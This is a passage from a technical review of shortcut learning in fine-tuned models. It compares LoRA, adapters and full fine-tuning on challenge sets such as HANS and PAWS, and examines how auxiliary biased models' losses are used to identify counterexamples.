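Four other parameter-efficient methods scored between 50.2% and 53.2% on HANS, so all six were close to guessing. Lee and colleagues attribute this to the strong regularisation that comes from training few weights, which still lets the model learn the shortcut but makes the counterexamples hard to learn. The HANS and FEVER-Symmetric results fit this account, but the PAWS results are mixed. On PAWS, adapters and LoRA scored slightly higher than full fine-tuning, while three of the other four methods scored lower.

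The loss curves also don't show that the delay is specific to counterexamples. A small training budget might slow the fitting of any difficult example, and some of full fine-tuning's advantage on the training counterexamples may come from memorisation. A third curve, for examples that are equally difficult but unrelated to the shortcut, would help separate these possibilities.

### Showing shortcut examples early and the others later

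Lee and colleagues tried to speed up the slow group by changing which examples the model sees in each epoch. They first train an auxiliary biased model, a version of BERT with only 4 million weights. If this model gives an example's correct label a high probability p, they treat the example as one that a shortcut can solve. They then sample the training data for each epoch with

sampling probability = α × p^S, where S = β − 2t/T

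Here t is the current epoch, T is the total number of epochs, and α and β are constants. With β = 1, S falls from about 1 to −1. If α is 0.5, an example with p = 0.9 has a sampling probability of about 0.45 at the start, 0.50 halfway through and 0.56 at the end. For an example with p = 0.1, it is about 0.05 at the start and 0.50 halfway through. The formula gives 5 at the end, so the example is presumably always included.

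With this method, HANS accuracy rose from 52.5% to 64.1% for adapters and from 51.0% to 58.2% for LoRA. MNLI accuracy also rose slightly. Lee and colleagues report that the models converged on unbiased examples about twice as fast. Some of that speed-up is expected, because later in training the method shows the model relatively more of the examples that the auxiliary model finds hard.

Lee and colleagues attribute the gains to the order, in which the model builds a foundation on shortcut examples before moving on to the rest. Their other results suggest that it matters more to reduce the number of shortcut examples late in training. For an example with p close to 1, the sampling probability stays close to α throughout, so α sets how many of the easiest examples remain. These are the adapter's results with β = 1:

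| α | MNLI accuracy (%) | HANS accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 81.2 | 69.4 |
| 0.5 | 84.1 | 64.1 |
| 0.8 | 83.8 | 56.2 |
| 1.0 | 83.4 | 51.2 |

If probabilities above 1 count as 1, then with α = 1 the second half of training uses the whole dataset. The model still sees the shortcut examples first, but it does no better on HANS than an ordinary adapter. Another variant, which started with the easier examples and added harder ones without removing any, scored 50.7%.

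The constant β sets when the formula stops favouring shortcut examples. With β = 0.5, this happens a quarter of the way through training, and HANS accuracy was still 63.4%. With β = 1.4, it happens 70% of the way through, and accuracy fell to 50.1%. A long initial emphasis on shortcut examples therefore doesn't seem necessary.

Lee and colleagues also reversed the order, using LoRA on Llama 3.2 1B. Accuracy on HANS was 65.1% when the shortcut examples came first, 61.3% with ordinary training and 59.8% when they came last. Because the order changes both the beginning and the end of training, these results don't show whether starting with the shortcut examples helps. A run that began with randomly chosen examples and ended with the harder ones would test this.

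### The same comparison on Llama

Lee and colleagues' results for Llama 3.2 1B are a further test of their explanation.

| Method | Weights trained (%) | MNLI accuracy (%) | HANS (%) | FEVER-Symmetric (%) | PAWS (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full fine-tuning | 100 | 87.8 | 67.8 | 64.5 | 37.0 |
| Adapter | 0.09 | 86.2 | 60.1 | 62.7 | 43.8 |
| LoRA | 0.03 | 86.0 | 61.3 | 65.2 | 44.6 |

LoRA is again worse than full fine-tuning on HANS, but the gap is 6.5 points instead of 11.5. The gap is smaller even though LoRA trains fewer weights here than it did on BERT, in absolute terms as well. The gap therefore can't be predicted from the number of trainable weights without considering the pre-trained model.

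On the other two challenge sets, LoRA scores higher than full fine-tuning. The difference on FEVER-Symmetric is too small to mean much, since the set has only 717 examples and each score has a sampling error of almost 2 points. The 7.6-point difference on PAWS is harder to dismiss, although both scores are below the 50% expected from random guessing.

Parameter-efficient fine-tuning therefore doesn't always increase reliance on shortcuts. The reason the results differ is unclear, because Lee and colleagues' loss curves cover only BERT on MNLI and FEVER. Curves for Llama on the Quora data would show whether LoRA fits those counterexamples earlier than full fine-tuning, or fits them later but learns something more general.

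### Learning rate and stopping time

A loss curve can also fall slowly because the learning rate is too low. *LoRA Primer*, from the AI company Thinking Machines Lab, advises that LoRA typically needs a learning rate 20 to 100 times as high as full fine-tuning, and that people often keep the full fine-tuning rate by mistake. Lee and colleagues searched rates from 0.00002 to 0.0005. If 0.00002 suits full fine-tuning of BERT, as in Tu and colleagues' experiments, the search reached only the lowest part of the recommended range for LoRA. But the recommendation depends on model size and may not apply to a model as small as BERT.

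Thinking Machines Lab also reports that LoRA performs worse when it changes only the attention layers, even with the same number of trainable weights. Lee and colleagues' LoRA probably changed only those layers. Rank-16 corrections to two attention matrices in each of BERT's 12 layers have 589,824 weights, or 0.54% of BERT's 110 million, which is close to their figure of 0.53%.

Steele's *Annotation Entropy Predicts Per-Example Learning Dynamics in LoRA Fine-Tuning* illustrates the problem more clearly. With full fine-tuning, the loss fell even on the examples that annotators disagreed about most. With LoRA, the loss on these examples was higher at the end of training than at the start. Steele attributes the rise to the low rank of LoRA's updates, but the LoRA models may instead have been at an earlier stage of learning. Steele used a learning rate of 0.00002 for every method and applied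 LoRA only to attention layers. In one set of runs on SNLI, RoBERTa's accuracy on ambiguous held-out pairs was 66.7% after full fine-tuning and 54.1% after LoRA with rank 4. BERT after LoRA with rank 1 scored 33.3%, which is chance.

The effect of rank also casts doubt on Steele's explanation. If a low rank caused the loss to rise, a higher rank should reduce the rise. But for Qwen2.5-3B, a language model with 3 billion weights, increasing the rank from 4 to 16 increased the rise from 0.098 to 0.131. Whatever the cause, LoRA also fits examples slowly when they are hard for reasons other than a known shortcut, so Lee and colleagues' counterexamples may not be a special case.

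Other studies suggest that better settings can narrow the gap in overall performance between LoRA and full fine-tuning. Thinking Machines Lab's *LoRA Without Regret* reports that the two perform about equally well across a range of dataset sizes and LoRA sizes that covers most uses of fine-tuning. *Task Format as a Factor in Adaptation* (2026) describes a stricter comparison from 2022, which used the same training procedure for both methods, selected models on separate held-out data and repeated each run with 10 to 20 random seeds. In that comparison, LoRA was 0.7 to 1.9 points worse on tasks with more than 1,000 training examples. Neither result shows how fast LoRA fits counterexamples, which have almost no effect on overall performance.

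HANS accuracy also depends on when training stops. Lee and colleagues report it for the saved model that did best on MNLI. The adapter's MNLI accuracy peaked at around 100,000 steps, or about eight epochs, but its HANS accuracy kept rising after that. They acknowledge that their selection method may therefore underestimate the adapter's HANS accuracy, which also varied widely between saved models. Part of the reported 10-point gap between adapters and full fine-tuning could come from the choice of saved model, so a plot of HANS accuracy over the whole of training is more informative than a single score.

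### Pre-training and model size

Tu and colleagues compared five models on MNLI and HANS. They used the same learning rate and number of epochs for all five.

| Model | Weights (millions) | Pre-training text (GB) | MNLI accuracy (%) | HANS accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-base without pre-training | 110 | 0 | 67.9 | 49.9 |
| BERT-base | 110 | 16 | 84.5 | 62.5 |
| BERT-large | 340 | 16 | 86.2 | 71.4 |
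| RoBERTa-base | 125 | 160 | 87.4 | 74.1 |
| RoBERTa-large | 355 | 160 | 89.1 | 77.1 |

Pre-training the base model on ten times as much text raised HANS accuracy by 11.6 points, and roughly tripling BERT's size raised it by 8.9. The effect of size is less certain because Tu and colleagues used batches of 32 for the base models and 16 for the large ones, so the large models had twice as many updates per epoch.

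The pattern doesn't hold on PAWS. The model without pre-training scored 40.6%, BERT-base 36.1% and RoBERTa-large 39.5%. Better pre-training may help a model learn from the counterexamples in MNLI but help little with the longer, more complex sentences in PAWS.

These scores don't measure when a model fits its training examples. RoBERTa might do better on HANS because it fits the MNLI counterexamples earlier, or because it learns a more general rule from them. It could also fit them later than BERT and still do better. Tu and colleagues plotted separate loss curves only for BERT-base, so their results don't show which of these is true.

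Du and colleagues instead count the training examples that a model forgets during fine-tuning, meaning those it first predicts correctly and later gets wrong. They use the base versions of BERT and ERNIE and the large version of RoBERTa.

| Training set | Examples | Forgotten by BERT | Forgotten by ERNIE | Forgotten by RoBERTa-large |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SNLI | 549,367 | 55,696 (10.1%) | 51,397 (9.4%) | 37,466 (6.8%) |
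| LCQMC | 238,766 | 15,589 (6.5%) | 18,591 (7.8%) | 17,846 (7.5%) |

The larger model forgot fewer examples on SNLI but not on LCQMC. One possible reason is that Du and colleagues trained it for three epochs on LCQMC and the other models for two, which gave it more chances to forget. They also used a learning rate of 0.000005 for RoBERTa and 0.00002 for the others on both datasets.

Some of the forgotten SNLI examples may be counterexamples. Extra training on the forgotten examples raised BERT's accuracy on HANS from 57.7% to 61.5%, but RoBERTa's only from 74.3% to 74.7%. However, the counts don't separate counterexamples from other examples or show when a model first learned an example.

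Differences in final accuracy can also be unrelated to a shortcut. *EDGE* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) added "!!" to some SNLI hypotheses and fine-tuned RoBERTa-base and GPT-2 with LoRA. It grouped examples by label and whether they had the marker, then reported accuracy on the worst-performing group. When the marker gave no information about the label, RoBERTa scored 78.6% and GPT-2 69.3%. When it usually indicated "entailment", the scores were 73.5% and 64.2%. GPT-2 was about nine points worse in both settings, but both models' scores fell by 5.1 points when the shortcut was available. The shortcut may not account for all of this drop, because the second setting had only a little over half as many marked examples.

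### When a larger model recovers and a smaller one does not

In small models trained from scratch, size can determine whether a model ever gets past a shortcut. In *When Data Imbalance Helps*, Chou and Hoang (2026) trained small transformers, the type of network that BERT and Llama use, to decide whether the sum of five integers is odd or even. The shortcut was to check whether the largest integer was odd or even, which gave the right answer for 90% of training examples. During training, they measured accuracy separately on new examples that fit the shortcut and new examples that contradicted it.

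The models all learned the shortcut almost immediately. All 30 runs with one layer and one attention head (a unit that selects which parts of the input to combine) were still using the shortcut after 15,000 epochs. With two layers and two heads, 23 of 30 runs later reached 100% accuracy on the examples that contradicted the shortcut. This recovery began anywhere from a few hundred to more than 10,000 epochs into training, so a single run would be a poor guide to when such a model recovers.

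Chou and Hoang suggest that the shortcut and the correct rule compete for the same weights in a one-layer model, while a second layer provides room for the correct rule. This resembles Lee and colleagues' account of parameter-efficient fine-tuning. But two-layer models did worse on a harder task, in which the label was the remainder after dividing the sum by three. They succeeded in at most 8 of 30 runs, while one-layer models succeeded in up to 15.

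The share of shortcut examples also changed which model looked better. When the shortcut was right half the time and so gave no information, the one-layer, one-head model solved the original task in 10 of 30 runs and the two-layer, two-head model in none. Chou and Hoang suggest that in balanced data the shortcut examples and counterexamples produce gradients of about equal size, so the model settles on neither rule. With 90% shortcut examples, the model soon fits the majority, whose gradients then shrink, giving the counterexamples more influence. Their measurements are consistent with this explanation but don't test it directly. A comparison of two models on one dataset may therefore not hold for a dataset with a different share of counterexamples.

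Recovery can also be temporary. With a stronger penalty on large weights, 21 of the 30 two-layer, two-head runs reached 100%, but 15 of these later fell back to nearly the shortcut's level. If fitting time were based on the first success, all 21 would count as having learned the task.

### Training before the shortcut becomes reliable

Pre-training might delay a shortcut by giving the model other features to use before it meets the biased data. Park, Lee and colleagues (2026) tested a version of this idea with images in *Early Cue Precision Shapes Visual Shortcut Learning in Controlled Cue-Manipulation Benchmarks*. They overlaid one of ten textures on photographs of ten kinds of objects and trained two image networks in two phases. They varied how often the texture matched the object in the first phase, then made the texture a highly reliable cue in the second.

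They then used test images in which the texture and the object indicated different classes. The table shows how often the networks chose the texture's class and how often they chose the object's, averaged over both networks and three random seeds.

| Texture matched object in phase one | Object chosen before phase two (%) | Texture chosen before phase two (%) | Object chosen after one epoch of phase two (%) | Texture chosen after one epoch of phase two (%) |
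|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% of the time (chance) | 30.5 | 6.8 | 4.7 | 82.7 |
| 75% of the time | 8.8 | 74.7 | 0.2 | 99.4 |

Early training on an unreliable texture kept the networks from relying on it at first, but one epoch of the second phase undid most of the benefit. After 48 epochs, the networks chose the texture every time, regardless of the first phase.

The benefit lasted longer in a simpler experiment with handwritten digits. After one epoch of the second phase, a small network whose early training had a 25% match still chose the correct digit 63.3% of the time, compared with 12.5% for one with a 75% match. So how quickly later training overwrites the effect of early training depends on the task.

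These networks learned from planted textures and had no large-scale pre-training, so the exact timing won't apply to language models. But the general pattern agrees with Tu and colleagues' finding that pre-trained models do poorly on HANS if the fine-tuning data contain too few counterexamples. It may also explain why Llama did worst when Lee and colleagues put the shortcut examples last, since training then ended with the data most likely to restore the shortcut.

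### Comparing curves from different models

A difference in fitting time between two models can come from the training settings rather than the models. If the learning rate is low enough for training to follow a smooth path, halving it doubles every fitting time. A model that fitted shortcut examples at step 100 and counterexamples at step 500 would then take 200 and 1,000 steps. The gap grows from 400 steps to 800, even though the model follows the same path and learns the examples in the same order. The ratio between the two times stays at five, so the ratio is safer to compare than the gap when learning rates differ.

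The best learning rate depends on the method, so using the same rate for every model doesn't solve the problem. *Learning Rate Scaling across LoRA Ranks and Transfer to Full Finetuning* (2026) finds that the best rate hardly changes with the rank in some LoRA set-ups. In others it is inversely proportional to the rank, so raising the rank from 4 to 16 calls for a quarter of the learning rate. *Learning Rate Matters* warns that the reported advantages of new LoRA variants often come from experiments with fixed or narrowly tuned settings. A reported difference in how fast two methods fit counterexamples could have the same cause.

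Batch size determines how many examples a step covers and how many steps an epoch contains. Lee and colleagues trained BERT for 20 epochs in batches of 32 and Llama for 5 epochs in batches of 8. On MNLI, both come to about 245,000 updates, but BERT was trained on each counterexample 20 times and Llama only 5 times. Plotting the two models' losses by step would not show this difference, and plotting them by epoch would not show that Llama had four times as many updates per epoch.

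One remedy is to compare the models at equal average loss instead of equal time. Researchers can save frequent snapshots of each model and plot its loss on counterexamples against its average loss on the whole training set. If one model still has a higher loss on counterexamples at the same average loss, slower overall training can't explain the difference. This works well for MNLI because Lee and colleagues' 295 counterexamples make up less than 0.1% of the data and barely affect the average. If counterexamples are common, it is better to match the models on their loss on shortcut examples.

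The two-weight model from earlier shows how much this can change a comparison. The table compares two versions, one with a task coordinate of size 1 and the other with a task coordinate of size 2. In both, the shortcut coordinate has size 2 and is right for 95% of examples.

| Size of the task coordinate | Step | Loss on shortcut examples | Loss on counterexamples |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 22 | 0.022 | 0.670 |
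| 2 | 1 | 0.022 | 0.598 |

The second version reaches in one step a point that the first reaches after 22. But when their losses on shortcut examples are the same, their losses on counterexamples differ by only 0.07. The number of steps measures how fast each model learns, while the comparison at matched loss measures how far the counterexamples lag behind the shortcut examples.

Comparing the two versions at a single matched point still leaves out part of the loss history. The counterexample loss in the first version rose to 1.59 before it fell, while in the second it never rose above its starting value. Plotting the whole loss curve, including the value before training, is therefore best.

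Park and colleagues used a similar method to check whether their less shortcut-reliant classifiers were merely undertrained. They trained two simple classifiers on the fixed features of a pre-trained image model. The first was trained on images whose texture matched the object half the time, and the second on degraded images whose texture always matched. The two were almost equally accurate on ordinary test images, at 89.4% and 89.1%. When texture and object disagreed, the first was right 72.5% of the time and the second 3.7%.

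To compare fine-tuned language models, researchers would also need to use the same lists of examples for every model, tune the learning rate separately for each method and repeat each run with several random seeds. A run on balanced data would give each model its own baseline. The extra delay on the biased data, beyond that baseline, measures the shortcut's effect better than the raw fitting time does.

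### Larger language models and preference tuning

Few studies of larger models provide the loss curves needed to compare timing. No published study from 2025 or 2026 appears to plot separate training losses for shortcut examples and counterexamples in a language model with several billion weights. Lee and colleagues report only accuracy for Llama 3.2 1B. Steele tracked the loss on individual examples in models of up to 3 billion weights, but grouped the examples by how much annotators disagreed.

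The same is true of *preference tuning*, which trains a model to favour one of two answers to the same prompt. Shuieh, Singhal and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing Robustness to Spurious Correlations in Post-Training Language Models*, compared ordinary fine-tuning with two preference methods, DPO and KTO, on Llama models with 3, 8 and 70 billion weights. They planted superficial patterns in 10% or 90% of the training data. In one case, only the preferred answers contained an irrelevant date.

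The preference methods did better on arithmetic problems, and ordinary fine-tuning did better on most questions about a document. Accuracy often fell when the pattern became more common, but sometimes it stayed the same or rose. The larger models may have been more robust, though Shuieh and colleagues call this result inconclusive. They measured accuracy only after training, so the differences could come from how early the models learned the pattern, how strongly they relied on it or how well they learned the task.

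A split loss curve would be possible for DPO, but its loss has a different meaning. It depends on how the probabilities of the two answers have changed since the start of training:

margin = k × [change in ln p(preferred answer) − change in ln p(rejected answer)]

loss = ln(1 + e^(−margin))

Here k is a positive constant. If training starts from the same model that DPO uses as its reference, both changes are zero at first and every pair has a loss of 0.69, which removes the problem of unequal starting losses. However, the loss can fall even if the preferred answer becomes less likely, as long as the rejected answer's probability falls by a larger factor. Researchers would therefore need to plot both probabilities as well as the loss.

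The choice of groups would matter too. In Shuieh and colleagues' date example, whenever only one of the two answers contains a date, it is the preferred answer. The remaining pairs lack the shortcut but don't contradict it. Relying on the date would not push a model toward the wrong answer in those pairs, so their loss could fall late without first rising. To see the rise that a misleading shortcut can cause, researchers would have to add pairs in which only the rejected answer contains a date.

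## Finding shortcut examples from their loss

Researchers have to sort the examples before they can plot a split loss curve, but they may not know which shortcuts a new dataset contains. Some therefore use the loss to sort the examples, taking a low loss early in training as a sign that an example contains a shortcut and a high loss as a sign that it contradicts one. The loss usually comes from an *auxiliary biased model*, which they deliberately keep weak or train only briefly. They usually do this to train a less biased main model by giving the high-loss examples more weight, but the same scores could also define the groups for a split loss curve.

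### What a biased model's loss should measure

Do, Nguyen and colleagues (2024), in *Revisiting the Dataset Bias Problem from a Statistical Perspective*, explain what the scores would mean in the ideal case. If the auxiliary model used only the shortcut feature, the probability it gave to the correct label would approximate

p(correct label | shortcut feature)

This is the share of examples with that feature that have that label. In McCoy and colleagues' count, 89% of the MNLI pairs with complete word overlap are entailments. A model that used only overlap would have a loss of about 0.11 on the shortcut examples and about 2.9 on the counterexamples, if the other two labels share the remaining 11% equally. On pairs without much overlap, it could only guess, with a loss near 1.10.

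In practice, auxiliary models also learn other cues and parts of the task, and they memorize individual examples. The main procedures differ in how they try to prevent this.

### Five ways to score the examples

Utama and colleagues limit the data by fine-tuning a copy of the main model for several epochs on a small random sample, such as 2,000 MNLI pairs. They then compute the probability that this copy assigns to the correct label of each remaining training example. A value near 1 marks an example as "potentially biased", and a value near 0 marks it as a harder example. The copy can't have memorised these examples because it has never trained on them.

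Sanh, Wolf and colleagues (2020) limit the model's size instead in *Learning from Others' Mistakes*. They fine-tune TinyBERT, which has two layers and 4 million weights, on all of MNLI. It reaches 67% accuracy on held-out MNLI pairs, compared with 84% for BERT. On HANS, it gets 99.8% of the entailment pairs right and 0.4% of the non-entailment pairs, so its answers almost always follow the overlap rule.

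Nam and colleagues train two networks side by side, one biased and one debiased. The biased network uses a different loss, called generalised cross-entropy:

loss = (1 − p^q) / q

Here p is the probability of the correct label, and q is a constant between 0 and 1. As q approaches 0, the formula becomes ordinary cross-entropy. A larger q multiplies each example's cross-entropy gradient by p^q, which shrinks the gradients of examples the network gets wrong. An example with p = 0.1 pushes up the score of its correct label nine times as hard as one with p = 0.9 under ordinary cross-entropy, but only about twice as hard with q = 0.7. The biased network therefore keeps concentrating on the examples that were easy for it at the start.

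The debiased network uses ordinary cross-entropy, but each example's loss is multiplied by a weight:

weight = biased network's loss / (biased network's loss + debiased network's loss)

Both losses in this formula are ordinary cross-entropy. A shortcut example with a loss of 0.05 in the biased network and 0.50 in the other gets a weight of 0.09, while a counterexample with losses of 3.0 and 1.0 gets 0.75. An example with a wrong label might have a loss of 3.0 in both networks, which gives a weight of 0.5. The weight therefore partly corrects for how hard an example is in general, which the biased network's loss alone does not.

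*Just Train Twice* (Liu, Haghgoo and colleagues, 2021) uses a simpler rule. It trains a model in the ordinary way for a limited number of steps and lists the training examples that the model misclassifies. It then trains a second model, repeating each listed example several times per epoch.

In *Increasing Robustness to Spurious Correlations using Forgettable Examples*, Yaghoobzadeh, Mehri and colleagues (2019) check after every training epoch whether the model classifies each example correctly. They call an example forgettable if the model gets it right and later gets it wrong, or never gets it right. They mainly use small networks trained for five epochs. On MNLI, 63,390 examples (16% of the training set) are forgettable for a network that ignores word order, and 17,748 are forgettable for BERT.

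### What the scores pick out in MNLI

Sanh and colleagues checked by hand what their small model gets wrong. They took 1,000 training pairs on which it was most confidently mistaken and sorted them by the label it had predicted:

| Model's wrong prediction | Share of the 1,000 errors (%) | Share with the matching cue (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Contradiction | 46 | 43, negation in the hypothesis |
| Entailment | 51 | 43, high word overlap |
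| Neutral | 3 | – |

So 86% of these errors fit one of two known shortcuts. This is good evidence that the most extreme scores pick out counterexamples, but the overlap criterion is loose. Sanh and colleagues count five shared words as high overlap, which many pairs with a long premise would meet by chance, and they don't report how many ordinary pairs meet this criterion. The hand check also covers only 1,000 errors. If the model is wrong on a third of the training set, as it is on held-out data, it makes about 130,000 errors, so less than 1% of them were checked.

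Yaghoobzadeh and colleagues compared whole sets of forgettable examples with the full dataset. They counted MNLI pairs whose hypothesis contains a cue for the "contradiction" label, such as "not", "never" or "any".

| Examples | Contradictions with such a word (%) | Other pairs with such a word (%) |
|---|---|---|
| All of MNLI | 31.5 | 10.4 |
| Forgettable for the network that ignores word order | 9.9 | 11.5 |
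| Forgettable for BERT | 14.2 | 12.3 |

In the first column, the forgettable contradictions include far fewer shortcut examples. The second column, which contains the counterexamples, hardly changes. For this cue, forgetting therefore mostly picks out contradictions without a negative word, which are shortcut-free. Word overlap gives a clearer result. Entailments have more overlap on average than the other pairs across all of MNLI, but less among the examples that are forgettable for the simple network.

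The forgettable examples are still useful for training. Extra fine-tuning on the 63,390 examples from the simple network raised BERT's accuracy on HANS from 62.9% to 70.5%, while the same number of random examples raised it to 63.6%.

Neither comparison gives the share of flagged examples that contradict a particular shortcut. However, McCoy and colleagues found 261 MNLI pairs that contradict the strict overlap rule, and even if BERT forgot all of them, they would make up only 1.5% of its forgettable examples.

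Low losses are similarly limited as a sign of shortcuts. In Utama and colleagues' ordinary fine-tuning run, the losses for a quarter of the MNLI training pairs, about 98,000, soon fell below 0.1. The training set contains about 41,000 contradictions with a negative word and 2,158 entailments with complete overlap. If all of these were in the low-loss quarter, they would make up 44% of it. The rest could contain other shortcuts or simply be easy.

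### Precision and recall

A more exact test uses data with known groups and hides the group labels from the detector. *Precision* is the share of flagged examples that are counterexamples, and *recall* is the share of all counterexamples that the detector flags. Studies measure both for counterexamples because shortcut examples are very common in these datasets. If 99% of examples fit the shortcut, a detector that labels every example a shortcut example is right 99% of the time.

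*Delving into Identify-Emphasize Paradigm for Combating Unknown Bias* (Zhao, Chen and colleagues, 2023) compares several scoring methods on images. In its version of Colored MNIST, 2% of the training images are counterexamples. In its version of CelebA, a set of celebrity photographs, 1% are counterexamples. The CelebA task is to tell blond hair from other hair, and the shortcut is gender. This experiment is closer to fine-tuning because the networks started from pre-trained weights.

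The table gives average precision, which summarises precision over all thresholds. A random ranking would score about 2% on Colored MNIST and 1% on CelebA. The recall figures use thresholds at which precision was 91–100% on Colored MNIST and 78–80% on CelebA.

| Source of the score | Average precision, Colored MNIST (%) | Average precision, CelebA (%) | Recall, Colored MNIST (%) | Recall, CelebA (%) |
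|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary model | 27.0 | 13.3 | 0.8 | 1.5 |
| Early stopping, as in *Just Train Twice* | 45.6 | 47.9 | 2.2 | 20.6 |
| Generalised cross-entropy, as in Nam and colleagues | 37.0 | 27.8 | 23.4 | 16.9 |
| The same, averaged over epochs | 89.3 | 52.1 | 45.7 | 27.3 |
| Zhao and colleagues' method | 98.8 | 67.6 | 84.8 | 50.0 |

Every method ranks the examples far better than chance, but most miss more than half of the counterexamples at a strict threshold. Averaging the scores over epochs helps a lot because the average also reflects how long the model took to fit each counterexample, whereas a single snapshot scores some of them after the model has already fitted them.

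Zhao and colleagues' own method trains two biased networks, mainly on examples that both already get right with high confidence. If only one network is confident about an example, the method updates that network to fit the example less well. Even this method finds only half of the counterexamples in CelebA, and a fifth of the examples it flags there are not counterexamples. On Waterbirds, a set of birds pasted onto land or water backgrounds, its precision is 78% and its recall is 65%.

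*Gradient Extrapolation for Debiased Representation Learning* (2025) also illustrates the trade-off between the two measures. With a strict threshold, it flagged about 28 of 55,000 training examples. All of them belonged to the minority group, but they made up less than 20% of its 249 members.

Precision is harder to achieve when counterexamples are rare. Garg, Aïvodji and colleagues (2026), in *Discovering Latent Groups for Robust Classification*, derive a formula for two-class tasks:

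share of errors that are counterexamples = (1 − ε)(1 − ρ) / [ερ + (1 − ε)(1 − ρ)]

Here ρ is the share of training examples that fit the shortcut, and ε is the share of predictions that depart from it. The formula gives these results:

| Examples that fit the shortcut (%) | Predictions that depart from it (%) | Errors that are counterexamples (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 95 | 2 | 72 |
| 95 | 10 | 32 |
| 99.5 | 2 | 20 |
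| 99.5 | 10 | 4 |

The model gets nearly all the counterexamples wrong in every row. The rows differ in how many shortcut examples it also gets wrong, relative to the number of counterexamples.

Garg and colleagues' measurements show the same problem. Their network sends the training examples it gets right to an "easy" branch and the others to a "hard" one, then learns to predict the branch as well as the class. On Waterbirds, the hard branch for landbirds received 82.2% of the landbirds on water, and the easy branch kept 92.3% of the landbirds on land. But the training set has only 184 landbirds on water and 3,498 on land. At these rates, the hard branch would contain about 151 landbirds on water and up to 269 on land, so as few as 36% of them could be counterexamples to the shortcut. The same calculation for blond people in CelebA gives 15%.

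A detector can help debias a model even when many of its flags are wrong, because giving extra weight to an ordinary example does little harm. *Perturbation Sensitivity at Convergence* (2026) describes a detector for Waterbirds that uses a model's sensitivity to changes in the image rather than its loss. It flagged about twice as many images as there are counterexamples, so at least half of the flags were wrong. Retraining with these flags still raised accuracy on the worst-performing group from 57.3% to 80.8% in a single run. A loss curve for the flagged examples would be much less reliable.

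Utama and colleagues' results need the same caution. With one standard debiasing method, their shallow model raised BERT's accuracy on HANS from 61.5% to 68.5%, about as much as a model built by hand to detect the known shortcut. Accuracy on MNLI fell from 84.5% to 80.7%. They suggest this happened because the shallow model captures several shortcuts at once, so more examples get less weight in training. But accuracy could fall in the same way if many of those examples were merely easy.

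### Hard examples and wrong labels

A biased model's loss can also be high on an example simply because the example is hard. Zhao and colleagues tested their method on a Colored MNIST training set in which colour and digit were unrelated, so there was no shortcut to find. The method tended to mark hard images as counterexamples and gave them extra weight. Its accuracy was 96.8%, slightly below the 97.8% of ordinary training and above the 95.1% of Nam and colleagues' method. Because a detector can list "counterexamples" even when the data contain no shortcut, such a list is not evidence that a shortcut exists.

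Wrong labels are a particular problem because a model that has learned the task will also have a high loss on them. In one example from FEVER, the claim dates a song to 1968, the evidence dates it to 1998, and the label is "supports". The model correctly answered "refutes". If even 1% of MNLI's labels were wrong, about 3,900 pairs would be mislabeled, 15 times the number of counterexamples that McCoy and colleagues counted.

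Chen, Kruengkrai and Yamagishi (2022), in *Outlier-Aware Training for Improving Group Accuracy Disparities*, tried to remove wrongly labelled examples from the error list used in *Just Train Twice*. They measured how far BERT's internal representation of each example was from the average for its labelled class, and treated the most distant examples as outliers. They then checked 100 outliers and 100 other examples from each dataset by hand.

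| Dataset | Wrong labels among 100 outliers | Wrong labels among 100 others |
|---|---|---|
| FEVER | 24 | 1 |
| MNLI | 10 | 4 |

The distance is clearly related to label errors, at least in FEVER, but most of the outliers had correct labels. Almost all the removed examples were labelled "supports" or "entailment". Some could have been real counterexamples, such as supported claims that contain a negation. Removing the outliers raised accuracy on MNLI's worst-performing group from 75.5% to 77.3%, but did not help FEVER's worst-performing group.

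Loss on examples the model has not trained on can also help distinguish counterexamples from mislabelled examples. If a model learns the task from one half of a dataset, its loss on counterexamples in the other half should eventually fall, because they follow the same task rule as the rest of the data. Its loss on mislabelled examples should stay high, because random label errors follow no rule. This method fails if the model keeps relying on the shortcut, or if the annotators made the same mistake repeatedly.

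### When the biased model learns the task

Training of the auxiliary model must also stop at the right time. In the two-weight model with B = 2 and p = 0.95, the list of errors contains exactly the counterexamples until step 22, when it becomes empty. The loss at that step is still much higher on the counterexamples than on the other examples, so a list of errors can miss a difference that is visible in the loss.

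Liu and colleagues choose the stopping time using a small validation set with group labels. They pick the settings that give the final model the best accuracy on its worst-performing group, and report that the validation group labels are essential. Their method therefore needs someone to know the shortcut, even though it doesn't need group labels for the training examples.

A loss designed to favour easy examples doesn't fully solve the problem. In *Revisiting the Importance of Amplifying Bias for Debiasing*, Lee, Park and colleagues (2022) trained one biased network with generalised cross-entropy and another directly on labels for the shortcut feature. Only 1% of the training images were counterexamples. The first network still did better on test images where the shortcut was uninformative, which suggests it had learned some of the task from that 1%.

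They also found that networks with different random starting weights use different cues. In photographs of faces, one network recognised gender mainly from the lips and another from the hairstyle. An image with only one of these cues could therefore count as a shortcut example in one run and a counterexample in the next. To address this, they train several networks briefly and take a majority vote. With five networks, they treat an image as a counterexample if at least three give its correct label a low probability.

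### Why the argument can become circular

If a researcher defines shortcut examples as those with a loss below 0.2 at step 1,000, their loss at that step must be lower than the loss of the other examples. A plot comparing the two groups will therefore look like shortcut learning even if the dataset contains no shortcut. The definition itself makes it true that "the model learns shortcut examples first", so the plot can't test that claim.

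Taking the scores from a second model makes the argument less circular but doesn't fix it. If TinyBERT's scores define the groups and the loss curves come from BERT, BERT could in principle fit the examples in a different order. But if the order is the same, the result shows only that the same examples are easy for both models, which might be because of a shortcut or something else, such as clearer wording.

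Garg and colleagues' formula has a related limit because it assumes that the network follows the shortcut in nearly all its predictions. The high share of counterexamples it predicts therefore can't be evidence that networks learn shortcuts first. Their measurements on Waterbirds can provide that evidence because the groups come from the known backgrounds, not the network's errors. The loss curves in *Curriculum Debiasing* can too, because their groups come from word overlap and label, not the tiny BERT's scores.

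Loss can still help to discover a shortcut if something other than loss defines the groups. For example, Sanh and colleagues noticed that their small model often predicted "contradiction" when the hypothesis contained a word such as "dull" or "boring". To test this, a researcher could use one half of MNLI to list such words, then group the pairs in the other half by label and by whether they contain a listed word. The researcher would then fine-tune a new model on that second half and compare the groups' loss curves. Because the groups were defined without looking at the loss, their curves could turn out to be the same, so a gap between them would be evidence of a shortcut.

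## What a low loss cannot show, and which tests can

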